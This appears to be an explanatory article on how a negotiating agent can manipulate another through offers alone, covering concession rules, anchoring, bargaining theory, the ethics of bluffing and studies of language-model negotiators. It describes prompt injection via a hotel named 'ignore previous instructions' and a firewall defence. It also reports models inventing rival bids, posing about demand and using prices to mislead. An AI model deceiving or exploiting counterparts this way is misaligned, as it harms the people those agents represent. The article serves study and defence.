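# Manipulating a negotiating agent through offers alone

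## What is a structured offer protocol, and what can an agent still do in it?

Automated negotiation is the branch of computer science that builds software agents to bargain for people or firms, for instance over the price of a part or the terms of a service contract. Under a structured offer protocol, an agent may send an offer, written as values in fixed fields, or it may accept, reject or leave. It cannot add an explanation. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (Vente, Kimmig and colleagues, 2020) calls this proposal-based negotiation and contrasts it with argumentation-based negotiation, in which agents also exchange claims and reasons.

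Before language models, negotiating agents normally exchanged offers without words because they could not use language. Language models can, so a counterpart can try to persuade, frighten or lie to them. Some designers therefore go back to bare offers as a defence. This helps, but a counterpart can still do harm through the size, order and timing of its offers. An agent that does this is the manipulator, and the agent it exploits is the target.

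### One negotiation, move by move

Suppose a seller and a buyer are bargaining over a single price. Each has a reservation price: the least a seller will accept, or the most a buyer will pay. The seller's is 60 and the buyer's is 100, and neither agent can see the other's. The prices from 60 to 100 make up the bargaining zone, which many authors call the zone of possible agreement. Any price strictly inside it leaves both sides better off than no deal. (Had the seller's limit been above the buyer's, there would be no zone and the right result would be no trade. The agents cannot tell at the start which situation they are in.)

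The protocol allows prices from 0 to 200 and runs for ten rounds, and both sides know this. There is no penalty for delay, so a deal in round 9 is worth as much as the same deal in round 1.

The buyer opens at time 0 with an offer of 50. In each later round, the seller moves first and the buyer second. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) defines a message format for bargaining over Agent2Agent, Google's standard for communication between agents. Each offer in this format contains an identifier for the negotiation, the turn number, the proposed terms and the deadline turn. Neither side can change the deadline once the negotiation exists.

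An agent that receives an offer has four possible replies:

- Accept closes the deal on exactly the terms of the last offer.
- A counter-offer puts a new price on the table in place of the old one. In the standard model, which Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents*, set out, an offer commits its sender only until the counter-offer arrives. The buyer cannot return in round 8 to a price that the seller named in round 3.
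- Reject turns the offer down without naming a new price, and the talks go on.
- Leave (or exit) ends the talks with no deal, and both sides get nothing.

The names of the moves vary between systems. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating language models, "Reject" ends the negotiation, as "leave" does here.

Suppose the seller asks 140 in round 1 and comes down by 10 each round, while the buyer goes up by 5. In round 6 the seller asks 90 and the buyer offers 80. The seller's next ask would also have been 80, so it accepts in round 7. The seller is following the acceptance test that Faratin and colleagues use, in which an agent accepts an offer if it is at least as good for the agent as the one it is about to send.

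If nobody has accepted an offer before round 10, the buyer makes a final offer in that round. The seller can accept it or end the negotiation without a trade, but cannot make a counteroffer. Other set-ups use hidden deadlines. In *Studying the Impact of Negotiation Environments on Negotiation Teams' Performance* (Sánchez-Anguix, Julián and colleagues, 2016), for example, each party has a private deadline, and the negotiation fails when either party reaches its own.

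Researchers measure how well each side did by its surplus share, the fraction of the bargaining zone it captures. At a price p, the buyer's share is (100 − p)/40 and the seller's is (p − 60)/40. A price of 80 gives each side half. A price of 95 gives the seller 87.5%, but the buyer is still better off than with no deal, so a target can be badly exploited without breaking its own limit.

Language models already bargain through typed offers of this kind, though most test systems also let them send free text. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,000 negotiations of up to ten rounds between DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3. The models had separate commands for making, accepting and refusing offers, and another for sending free-text messages. *TERMS-Bench* likewise attaches a free-form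 message to each move. *LLM-X* (Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan, 2026) describes an exchange that checks every message against a fixed format and supports alternating offers, but the agents in its experiments were Python scripts standing in for language models.

Albayaydh and Zhao's format has no message field. They tested it in 2026 on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout, with 30 runs per condition. Every run under the format ended in a deal, compared with about 97% and 93% when the same models negotiated in open conversation. So even small models can follow such a protocol. The experiment did not test whether one model could use the protocol to exploit the other.

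### What goes when the words go

Some attacks require text. Without it, a seller cannot invent a rival bidder, claim that a price below 95 would bankrupt it, or insert an instruction telling the buyer's model to ignore its spending limit.

Models sometimes invent outside options when they can write free text. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models bargain over a house, each against a copy of itself. In the free-text version, o4-mini made up an outside option in 7% of negotiations and GPT-4.1-nano in 5%, compared with 3% for people in the same task.

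The best evidence on injected instructions and persuasion comes from Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*. They placed a converter between an assistant and an outside agent. It turns each incoming message into permitted fields, and a program that uses no language model then deletes whatever does not fit. In travel-planning tasks with GPT-5 as the assistant, 55% of attempts to manipulate it succeeded without protection and 1% succeeded with the converter alone.

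Even so, a field that accepts arbitrary text gives the sender a way to pass messages to the other agent. A hotel can be named "ignore previous instructions", so Abdelnabi and colleagues replace such names with labels like "hotel_3" before the assistant reads them. The exit message in Albayaydh and Zhao's format may have the same problem, because it must include a reason code. A code from a closed list can carry very little information, but the sender could put any message in a free-text code.

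Abdelnabi and colleagues describe the result as a guarantee that there is no channel for manipulation. That is about right for persuasion and injected instructions but too strong for bargaining, because the price field is a channel. Their program checks that a price is a number and, optionally, that it falls within a permitted range. In the example above, asks of 80 and 200 both pass.

### What the sender still controls

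A manipulator confined to offers still chooses the number in each offer and the order of those numbers. The sequences 140, 120, 100 and 140, 139, 138 are equally valid, but they suggest very different sellers. The manipulator also chooses in which round to concede and, where a real clock is running, how long to wait before replying. It can repeat an offer unchanged, or it can leave. Since each side's limit is private, the other side has to infer what it can from these choices, so offers can mislead it just as written statements can.

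Protocol checks do not prevent manipulation through offers. Albayaydh and Zhao say that their format restricts the form of legal moves but leaves the strategy open. Their checking layer does flag an offer that is worse for its sender than the sender's previous one, because the agent may be confused. But this criterion covers every honest concession and misses an outrageous opening offer.

Removing the words may not change prices much either. Shah and colleagues repeated their house sale with numbers only. The bargaining zone was $225,000 to $235,000.

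| Negotiators | Median price, free text | Median price, numbers only | Buyer's surplus share, numbers only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | $230,000 | $230,000 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | $228,000 | 70% |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $226,000 | 90% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | 100% |

These models' tendency to settle near the seller's limit did not depend on conversation. Each model was playing itself, so the figures are evidence of a one-sided tendency, not of successful manipulation. A manipulator could still look for such a tendency.

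### Concession rules

An agent needs some way to choose its next price. A concession rule sets the next offer from the time elapsed, the other side's offers, or both. The standard time-based rule comes from Faratin and colleagues, and for a buyer it reads:

offer(t) = opening + (reservation − opening) × (t/T)^(1/β)

Here t is the time elapsed, T is the deadline, and β is a positive number that the designer picks. At t = 0 the last term is zero and the buyer offers its opening price. At t = T the fraction equals 1 and the buyer offers its reservation price. A seller can use the same formula with its own opening and reservation prices, and its price then falls instead of rising.

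(The original notation looks different. It gives the buyer a range of prices from min to max and a constant κ that fixes the opening at min + κ(max − min), then closes the remaining gap with the same power of t/T. A range of 0 to 100 with κ = 0.5 gives an opening of 50, and the two versions agree at every t.)

β decides when the buyer gives way. With the opening at 50, the reservation price at 100 and T = 10, the formula produces these offers:

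| Round | β = 0.2 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 86.2 |
| 5 | 51.6 | 75.0 | 93.5 |
| 8 | 66.4 | 90.0 | 97.8 |
| 9 | 79.5 | 95.0 | 99.0 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

A β below 1 gives a Boulware rule, under which the buyer concedes little until the deadline is near and then concedes fast. A β of 1 gives equal steps, and a β above 1 gives a conceder rule, under which the buyer concedes early. Some papers reverse the names. Shah and colleagues, for example, use the same kind of exponent but call values above 1 Boulware, although a buyer following their printed formula with an exponent parameter of 2 would have covered 71% of its range halfway to the deadline.

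The Boulware buyer in the first column is tough for eight rounds, then concedes two thirds of its entire range in the last two. Sierra, Faratin and Jennings note in a footnote to *A Service-Oriented Negotiation Model between Autonomous Agents*, an earlier account of the same model, that Boulware tactics assume a very narrow range, so that the final offer hardly differs from the first. A range of 50 is too wide for that assumption to hold, so the buyer is tough only in the sense that it concedes late.

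The tactic is named after Lemuel Boulware, a vice president of General Electric who reshaped its dealings with unions after a damaging strike in 1946. According to the appeals judge Kaufman (1969) in *National Labor Relations Board v. General Electric Company*, the company researched what its workers wanted, put everything it was willing to give into one "fair, firm offer", and would not change it merely because the union disagreed. It scorned ordinary haggling, in which both sides start from absurd demands and meet in the middle. In 1960 the company changed its offer very little, and the union gave in after a strike of about three weeks. The policy also relied on a huge publicity campaign aimed at the workers, which an offers-only protocol does not allow. The version used in automated negotiation keeps the long refusal to move but adds a surrender at the deadline, which was not part of Boulware's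 approach.

In the other common family of rules, an agent copies its counterpart. Suppose the seller has just lowered its price from 120 to 100 and the buyer's last offer was 60.

- Absolute tit-for-tat matches the amount of the concession: the seller fell by 20, so the buyer rises by 20, to 80.
- Relative tit-for-tat matches the ratio: 120/100 is 1.2, so the buyer multiplies its own offer by 1.2, to 72.

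Neither rule lets the agent concede past its reservation price. Sierra and colleagues recommend imitation for agents under little time pressure, to protect them against exploitation, but note that two imitators with no deadline might bargain forever. An agent can also mix rules. In an example from Faratin and colleagues, an agent gives time three times as much weight as its opponent's behaviour.

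### Five ways to exploit the target

With the buyer as the target and the seller as the manipulator, the exploits are these:

- In an extreme first offer, the seller opens at 180 instead of 110 because the first number put forward tends to pull later offers and the final price towards it, an effect known as anchoring.
- In a misleading concession pattern, the seller asks 110, then 104, then 101, then 100, as if it were closing in on a limit just below 100, when its limit is 60.
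- In deadline brinkmanship, the seller withholds agreement until time is nearly out, so that the buyer must accept poor terms or get nothing.
- In probing, the seller makes offers that it does not expect the buyer to accept, in order to learn how the buyer concedes (Sierra and colleagues already observed that a few random offers are enough to give tit-for-tat away).
- In the exploitation of a predictable concession rule, the seller works out which sequence of offers draws the most from the rule it faces, and against every column of the buyer's table above it need only wait for round 10.

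## Why does removing words not remove the incentive to mislead?

An offer is both a proposal and evidence about its sender's reservation price. When a seller asks 90, the buyer has reason to think the seller's limit is 90 or lower, and perhaps not much lower if the seller's last few concessions were small. The buyer uses that estimate to decide what to offer next, so the seller can gain by choosing its asking price to influence the estimate.

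Removing words doesn't remove the incentive to mislead, because the seller still gains if the buyer overestimates the seller's limit. If the seller's limit is 60 and the buyer's is 100, a buyer who knew the seller's limit could offer 61 and wait. A buyer who wrongly put it at 95 would offer 96, because a deal at 96 still beats no deal, and the seller would get 35 more. In open conversation, the seller might create that false estimate by saying "I can't go below 95." With offers alone, it needs a series of asks that levels off just above 95.

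Offers may even be more convincing than words. Any seller can type a sentence, but one that holds out for 96 risks losing the sale, so a sensible buyer gives more weight to the seller's refusal to go lower.

*LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) records a language model using prices to mislead, without any free text. Two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra bargained over one item. Each could send only an offer, a counter-offer, an acceptance, a stock refusal or a notice that it was leaving, and before each move it wrote a private plan that the other copy never saw. In one negotiation, the seller's minimum was $1,000 and the buyer's maximum was $1,100. The seller opened at $2,000, planning to "set the tone for a high final price". When the buyer offered $1,050, the seller noted in its plan that this was acceptable but asked for $1,200 anyway, expecting to get more. The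 prompt had told both agents to be strategic and aggressive, so the example doesn't show that the model would do this unprompted.

### Shading a sealed bid

*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) studies a game even simpler than a structured offer protocol. The buyer and the seller each submit one sealed price. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. Otherwise they do not trade. Both sides still have a reason to misstate their limits, even though a game without rounds gives them no chance to fake a concession pattern, stall until a deadline or probe the other side.

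The buyer's limit is v and the seller's limit is c. Each is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, independently of the other, and each side knows only its own limit.

Suppose first that the seller is honest and asks exactly c. If the buyer bids slightly less than v, it saves half the difference between v and its bid on each trade that still happens. It loses only the trades in which c lies between its bid and v, and it would have gained little from those. Its best bid is 2v/3, which raises its expected gain by a third over honest bidding. If the buyer were honest instead, the seller would likewise gain by asking more than c, so honest bidding by both sides is not stable.

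In equilibrium, meaning that each side's rule is the best reply to the other's, the two rules are:

buyer's bid = 2v/3 + 1/12

seller's ask = 2c/3 + 1/4

The buyer's rule is easy to check. Under the seller's rule, asks spread evenly between 1/4 and 11/12. If the buyer raises its bid b by a tiny amount, it wins a few more trades, each worth v − b. It also pays half of the increase on every trade that it would have made anyway, and the asks that lead to those trades cover a range of length b − 1/4. The gain and the cost balance when v − b = (b − 1/4)/2, which rearranges to b = 2v/3 + 1/12. (With v below 1/4 the formula puts the bid above the buyer's own limit. That is harmless, because the bid is then still below 1/4 and no seller asks so little.)

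Trade happens when the bid is at least the ask, which requires v − c ≥ 1/4. Pairs with a smaller positive gap fail to trade, although both would have gained.

The buyer and seller of the running example are such a pair. If each thinks the other's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 200, the buyer, with a limit of 100, bids 83.3, and the seller, with a limit of 60, asks 90. The bid is below the ask, so there is no deal, and they lose the 40 they could have shared.

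Averaged over all possible pairs, the available gains are 1/6 and the realised gains are 9/64, so the pairs capture 27/32 of the available gains, or about 84%. About 44% of the pairs that should trade do not, but most of them had little to gain, so they account for only 16% of the available gains.

Neither side fools the other in this equilibrium. The bid rises steadily with v, so a seller that knows the formula and later sees the bid of 83.3 can work out that the buyer's limit is 100. A seller that took 83.3 as the buyer's true limit would be making its own mistake. The damage comes from both sides shading their offers at once.

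*The Sealed Bid Mechanism* covers eight experiments in which human subjects' behaviour was broadly consistent with the straight-line rules above. The subjects captured a large part of the gains, even though the game has many equilibria of widely differing efficiency. In the model in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, repeated offers reveal private information gradually, at a rate that depends on how much each side loses from delay.

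### What no protocol can do

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that no negotiating protocol can remove the loss.

The argument starts from the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, we can imagine a mediator who asks each side in confidence for its limit, works out what players with those limits would have done in that equilibrium, and carries out the result. Neither side can gain by lying to the mediator. If it could, it could also have gained by playing the original game differently, which is impossible in an equilibrium. So for every protocol in which the parties shade their offers, there is another with the same outcomes in which they report their limits honestly.

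In the honest twin of the sealed-bid game, the mediator orders a trade when v − c is at least 1/4 and sets the price at (v + c + 1/2)/3. Suppose our buyer and seller truthfully report 100 and 60. On the scale of 0 to 200, their gap of 40 is less than the required 50, so the mediator has to refuse the trade even though it knows both would benefit. Each side now does best by reporting honestly, but only because the mediator shades the reports for them.

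Since every game has such a twin, Myerson and Satterthwaite needed to examine only honest mediators. Their theorem holds under these conditions:

- One seller may sell one indivisible object to one buyer. Each knows its own valuation and treats the other's as random, and the two valuations are independent.
- Each valuation could fall anywhere in some interval, with positive probability density throughout, and the two intervals overlap.
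- Both sides are risk-neutral, and money is worth the same to them whether or not they hold the object.
- Each side, whatever its valuation, expects at least to break even by taking part.
- Nobody outside the bargain puts money in.

Under these conditions, no equilibrium of any protocol produces a trade in exactly the cases where the buyer values the object more than the seller does. Myerson and Satterthwaite also found that when limits are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best achievable result is the same 27/32 as in the sealed-bid game. None of the conditions concerns messages, so allowing free text doesn't change the best achievable result among fully rational players.

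A designer can therefore make honesty optimal, at a price. The simplest way is to fix the price at 1/2 and let each side answer yes or no. Lying about one's limit then achieves nothing, but only 3/4 of the possible gains survive. The mediator above does better, at 27/32. To get all of them, an outsider must pay. The buyer could pay the seller's stated limit, the seller could receive the buyer's stated limit, and the outsider could cover the difference. Neither side's report would affect its own price, so neither would gain from a lie, and every worthwhile trade would happen. The outsider would lose 1/6 per pair on average, which is as much as the whole gain from trade, and Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no scheme can do it for less. (A broker out for profit would go the other way. The broker's best policy is to close only deals with a gap of at least 1/2, which halves the total gains.)

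The theorem's conditions matter. If the seller's valuation can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade without a subsidy. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that full efficiency also becomes possible if the parties are risk-averse enough, or if their wealth affects their choices strongly enough. Many real contracts also have several terms. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, study the case of two assets, which the original theorem does not cover.

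The theorem does not prove that agents confined to offers are open to the exploits listed earlier. In equilibrium, each side knows how the other chooses its offers and discounts them accordingly. An extreme opening or a feigned limit gains a manipulator more only against a target that fails to do this, and the theorem doesn't show how many such targets exist. A designer can fix such a target without contradicting the theorem. The theorem also concerns total gains, and a manipulator that moves the price from 80 to 95 leaves the total unchanged.

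If two agents trade more efficiently than any equilibrium allows, at least one of them could earn more by bargaining differently. Deng and colleagues' agents struck a deal in about 92% of cases, against an upper bound of around 74% in related models. No existing model matches their set-up exactly, so this comparison proves nothing about Gemini 1.0 Ultra. But a very high agreement rate can mean that an agent gives way too readily, which is bad for its owner.

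### Manipulation or hard bargaining?

Both sides of the sealed-bid game misstate their limits, and each expects the other to do the same. If that alone counted as manipulation, nearly all bargaining would be manipulative, so the word needs a narrower test. Three possible tests are worth comparing.

A belief test asks whether the sender's offers leave the target with a false belief, for instance about the sender's limit. A procedure test asks whether the sender profits from a flaw in the way the target chooses its offers. An objection test asks whether the target's principal, the person or firm it bargains for, would object on learning how the other side got its price. Here is how they judge three tactics of a seller whose limit is 60:

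| Tactic | False belief? | Flaw in procedure? | Principal would object? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High opening (asks 180) | Only if the buyer takes 180 as a clue to the limit | Yes, if an absurd number still pulls the buyer's offers up | Probably not, since most people expect haggling |
| Feigned limit (asks 110, 104, 101, 100) | Yes | Only if the buyer treats shrinking steps as proof | Depends on whether the principal expects bluffing |
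| Stalled clock (concedes nothing until round 10) | No, since both sides know the deadline | Yes, if the buyer's rule takes it to 100 in round 10 | Probably not to the waiting, but perhaps to trial runs that revealed the rule |

The belief test works well for the feigned limit but does not cover the stalled clock at all, which is a serious omission. In the running example, the buyer has a strong position because it makes the last offer. If its rule ends at an offer of 100, it gives that position away, since it earns nothing even if the seller accepts. The seller need not mislead the buyer about anything for this to happen.

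The procedure test handles that case but needs a standard for what counts as a flaw. Real sellers do slow their concessions as they near their limits, so a buyer can reasonably infer something from shrinking concessions. A buyer that loses by making this inference has not obviously malfunctioned. The test also covers accidents, such as a seller that always asks 95 and profits heavily at the expense of the buyer in the example without any model of why this works.

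The objection test accounts for what people in a given market expect and focuses on whoever bears the loss. But nobody can apply it during the negotiation, and its result depends on the principal. A purchasing manager may not mind a feigned limit that would anger someone who had sent an agent to buy a used car, and some principals will object to any bad price.

A better test is whether the tactic would still work if it were disclosed. Manipulation by offers means deliberately choosing the size, order or timing of offers so that the target accepts worse terms than it would if it understood the sender's method and could act on that knowledge. Hard bargaining still works when the other side understands it. A seller with a second buyer waiting at 94 can refuse anything below 95 and explain why without weakening its position. But the feigned limit stops working once the buyer learns that the seller's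 asks level off near 100 whatever its real limit is, and the stalled clock stops working once the buyer can change its rule. The opening of 180 counts as manipulation to the extent that it makes the buyer pay more. If the buyer ignores the number, it is only a failed attempt.

This definition leaves open whether manipulation is wrong.

### Is it acceptable to bluff about a limit?

Many people think bluffing is acceptable in business. The best-known defence of this view is Albert Carr's "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?" (1968), in the *Harvard Business Review*. Carr compared business to poker, a game with its own ethics, in which bluffing does not reflect badly on a player's character. *Albert Carr on Business Ethics* includes the line "No one expects poker to be played on the ethical principles preached in churches." Kirkpatrick (2002) notes in *A Critique of "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?"*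 that the permitted moves include bluffing and not telling the whole truth.

American legal ethics makes a similar allowance. Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to a third person. Under comment 2, which Washington Courts include in that state's version of the rule, negotiators by convention do not ordinarily treat estimates of price or value, or a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement, as statements of material fact. According to the Texas comment, quoted by Legal Ethics Texas in *Ethics Question of the Month July 2020* (2020), listeners may view such statements "merely as negotiating positions". Hope Todd, in a 2016 column for the D.C. Bar, concluded that the rule "permits a degree of guile".

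If a lawyer is allowed to say that a client will not take less than 100 when the client would take 60, it is hard to see why a seller's agent should not be allowed to ask for 100 and stay there. An agent that only makes an offer claims nothing about the seller's limit.

One reply to Carr is that the comparison with poker is weak, because poker players choose to play, know the rules and expect to be bluffed, while a person who sends an agent to buy a washing machine may do none of these things. Another is that much of Carr's case is empirical. He argued that business people accept these practices and that anyone who refuses to use them is at a serious disadvantage, but a practice can be wrong even if both claims are true.

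Some lawyers also want a stricter rule. McDermott (2016), in *Negotiating on Behalf of Low-Income Clients*, cites Alvin Rubin, who argued in 1975 that lawyers owe "something more than the morality of the market place". McDermott, however, worries that requiring more honesty would hurt poor clients. The existing rule is already unclear about how far a lawyer may mislead the other side about the amount a client has authorised, though it is usually read as requiring the truth. Poor clients often need money quickly and will settle for less, so they have the most to lose if the other side learns their limit. Between software agents, a rule against disguising one's limit would likewise bind the target as well as the manipulator, and it would hurt whichever needed a deal more.

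These defences cover only tactics that negotiators accept by shared convention. Experienced negotiators know that opening prices are inflated and that a "final" price may not be final, but they have no comparable understanding that one side may run a program against the other's agent until it finds the round in which the agent collapses. Carr's argument and comment 2 defend the feigned limit reasonably well, at least between professionals. They are a much weaker defence of the stalled clock when the seller is exploiting a rule that the buyer's principal does not know about.

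### What changed when language models lost their words

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) provides the most direct test of removing messages. In its task, a seller that makes a product for 30 a unit bargains over quantity and total payment with a shop that resells it for 60 a unit. The shop knows whether demand will be high (about 80 units) or low (about 40), while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. They alternate offers for up to ten rounds and get nothing if they fail to agree.

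Liang and Xu ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, each negotiating against a copy of itself. They varied the buyer's demand, which side moved first and each side's cost of delay, which made 16 conditions, and ran each model 15 times per condition. In these 2,160 negotiations, the agents could send free-text messages alongside their offers. Liang and Xu then ran another 2,160 in which the agents could only send numbers and accept or reject.

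A seller that knows demand is high can hold out for more, so the buyer has a clear reason to mislead, and some models did. In the runs with messages, Liang and Xu had Claude Haiku 4.5 classify each buyer's turns from its messages and private reasoning. High-demand buyers posed as low-demand ones in 13.8% of their turns on average, and low-demand buyers posed as high-demand ones in 1.3%. The labels are approximate and do not separate posing through offers from posing through messages.

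Taking the words away had a modest effect overall. Agreement fell from 98.9% to 96.4%, the average negotiation lengthened from 2.98 rounds to 3.15, and the share of the possible gains that the agents realised fell from 95.4% to 92.8%. The average buyer's share of the surplus hardly moved, from 53.5% to 54.8%. The averages hide shifts in opposite directions:

| Model | Buyer's share with messages | Buyer's share, numbers only | Statistically detectable shift |
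| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.8% | 64.1% | Towards buyer |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 51.3% | Towards buyer |
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 40.5% | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.3% | 41.7% | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.4% | 45.9% | Towards seller |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.9% | 50.2% | Towards seller |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.7% | 50.0% | None |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.8% | 60.2% | None |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.4% | 91.0% | None |

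GPT-5-mini's sellers evidently benefited from messages, since their share of the surplus fell by over nine percentage points without them. Sellers using the two Gemini 3 models gained share instead. GPT-4o-mini's jump is the largest but also the least reliable, because 36% of its deals in the version with messages lost money for one side. So a firm that switches to bare offers cannot assume that the change will be neutral between buyer and seller, or that it will favour the same side with every model.

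In Shah and colleagues' house sale, one-sided prices stayed one-sided without words. Qwen3-Max fits this pattern, as its sellers gave away about 91% of the surplus both with and without words.

Liang and Xu did not test how much, if anything, an opponent could gain by deliberately exploiting such a soft seller through offers alone. No agent in the numbers-only runs was told to exploit the other, and each faced an opponent with the same habits as itself. The closest they came to testing a mismatch was a separate set of 1,440 negotiations between the three providers' top models, in which Gemini 3 Pro took 79% of the surplus when it bought from Qwen3-Max. Those agents could send messages, and they too were bargaining normally.

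## How does an extreme first offer move the final price?

An extreme first offer is the easiest of the five exploits to carry out, since it takes only one number. In the running example, the seller asks for 180 in round 1 instead of 110, although it has no chance of selling at that price.

Final prices tend to be higher after higher opening offers, among both people and language models. But a weakness in the buyer is only one possible reason, and buyers can be weak in more than one way.

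### Why a price that nobody will pay can still matter

A number can shift people's estimates even when it is irrelevant to what they are estimating. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman (1974), people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. The usual explanation is that people start from the number in front of them and adjust too little. A buyer with this weakness might plan to offer 50 but then offer 65, because 50 looks stingy next to the seller's 180.

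An opening can also move a buyer that reasons sensibly, because openings usually carry some information about the seller's cost. Suppose the buyer assumes that sellers open at 1.5 times cost and will accept anything above cost. An opening of 90 then implies a cost of 60, and an opening of 150 implies a cost of 100. If the buyer's own limit is 100, it could at best break even after an opening of 150. A manipulator whose real cost is 60 would do better to open at 142.5, which implies a cost of 95, and the buyer should then be willing to offer 96. If most sellers do open at 1.5 times cost, the buyer's assumption is a good one, and the manipulator profits from the other sellers' consistency.

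By the same reasoning, an opening offer that is too extreme backfires. An ask of 180 implies a cost of 120, which is more than the buyer can pay, so the buyer should conclude that there is no bargaining zone and leave.

Some buyers accept the first proposal that satisfies their limits. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), from Microsoft, describes a simulated market in which AI assistants shop on behalf of customers among AI-run businesses, with free-text messages allowed. All the models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, favoured the first proposal so strongly that replying fast gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. This bias concerns the order in which proposals arrive, so an extreme price does not exploit it. If a buyer has a limit of 100 and accepts the first price it can afford, the seller should ask 99, because the buyer would not accept an opening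 ask of 180.

### How extreme is too extreme?

A high opening can end the talks, so the seller has to weigh that risk against the better price. Suppose a moderate opening leads to a price of 80 and carries a 5% risk of breakdown. The seller's limit is 60, so its expected gain is 0.95 × 20, or 19. A higher opening would raise the price to 88, for a gain of 28 if there is a deal. The higher opening is better only if the chance of a deal is more than 19/28, or equivalently if the risk of breakdown is below about 32%.

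In general, if c is the seller's limit, the higher opening pays when

new risk < 1 − (1 − old risk) × (old price − c) / (new price − c)

The breakdown risk a seller can tolerate depends heavily on c, the seller's limit. If c were 75, the same rise from 80 to 88 would justify a risk of up to 63%, since the seller would lose a gain of only 5 if talks failed. If c were 40, it would justify a risk of up to 21%. A seller with little room to concede can therefore risk the most extreme opening offers, which gives the buyer some reason to treat a high ask as a sign of high cost.

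How much a high opening raises the risk of breakdown depends on the target. A person may take offence. A buyer following the time-based rule from the first section makes the same offers after an ask of 180 as after one of 110, so the opening alone neither makes it walk away nor improves its offers. A buyer that matches concessions gives the seller a separate reason to start high, because a higher opening leaves more to concede. A manipulator that negotiates thousands of times with copies of one agent can also measure the breakdown risk instead of guessing it.

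### What happens when people negotiate

In three experiments by Galinsky and Mussweiler (2001), whichever side made the first offer got the better price, and first offers strongly predicted final prices. The advantage disappeared when the person receiving the offer focused on the other side's alternatives, the other side's limit or their own target. This gave the recipient no new facts, and a recipient who had already drawn the right conclusion from the offer would have had no reason to respond differently. The result therefore suggests insufficient adjustment from the first offer.

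In a meta-analysis of negotiation studies, Orr and Guthrie (2005) found a correlation of about 0.5 between the opening offer and the outcome. That is a large effect for psychology, but it leaves about three quarters of the variation in outcomes unexplained.

*Startup Contracting and Entrepreneur-Investor Bargaining (Long Version)* (2026) reports an experiment in which entrepreneurs and investors bargained over shares. Each extra point that an entrepreneur initially offered an investor was associated with 0.29 to 0.40 extra points in the investor's final share, depending on the regression. More aggressive openings made disagreement more likely but improved the terms when the two sides did agree. Average prices from completed deals therefore overstate the benefit of tough openings, because they leave out the negotiations that those openings caused to fail.

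Other experiments show that opening first, or opening high, can backfire:

- Schweinsberg, Ku and colleagues (2012), in *Starting High and Ending with Nothing*, found that extreme first offers can offend the people who receive them and lead to an impasse.
- Maaravi and Levy (2017), in *When Your Anchor Sinks Your Boat*, found that moving first can hurt when one side knows the background facts and the other knows none. A seller who opens at 85 because it has no idea that the buyer would pay 100 has given away 15 before the buyer says anything.

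Software can profit from people in the same way. According to Bergemann and colleagues, the buying agents that Green and Plunkett (2022) trained on records from eBay's Best Offer system did better than human buyers by opening more aggressively and bargaining for longer. Buyers and sellers in that system alternate offers, much as they would in a structured offer protocol. But because the agents were also more patient than people, we cannot tell from this comparison how much their openings contributed.

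### Why first and final prices rise together in self-play

Ríos, Manrique and colleagues report the highest correlations for language models in *The Illusion of Rationality* (December 2025). They ran 100 self-play games, in which a model bargained with a copy of itself in free text and the seller always spoke first. They drew each seller's cost from 20 to 40 and each buyer's value from 60 to 80, then rescaled every price so that 0 stood for the seller's cost and 1 for the buyer's value.

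The rank correlation between the rescaled opening price and the rescaled final price was 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that sorting the games by opening price and by final price gave the same order. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, did not remove the pattern. The correlation rose from 0.71 at the lowest temperature to 0.90 at the highest for Claude, and from 0.90 to 0.92 for Gemini.

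These correlations are weak evidence for the strong anchoring that Ríos and colleagues infer from them, because rescaling the prices can itself produce a high correlation. Suppose every seller opened at 50 and every game ended at 45, whatever the cost and value. The opening could not be influencing the result, since neither ever changes. The rescaled prices would still vary together, because the costs and values used to rescale them vary from game to game. With costs and values drawn from the ranges above, the correlation between the rescaled opening and final prices would be about 0.96.

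The real data are fairly close to this imaginary case, since many sellers opened at 50 or another multiple of five, whatever their costs. Some of the measured correlation may therefore come from the rescaling. Using unscaled prices would avoid this problem but create another, because a seller with a high cost has good reason both to open high and to refuse a low final price.

A shared strategy can have the same effect as a shared cost. If a model happens to bargain hard in one game, it may open high and then concede slowly. The slow concessions would raise the final price even if the opening offer had no effect on the buyer.

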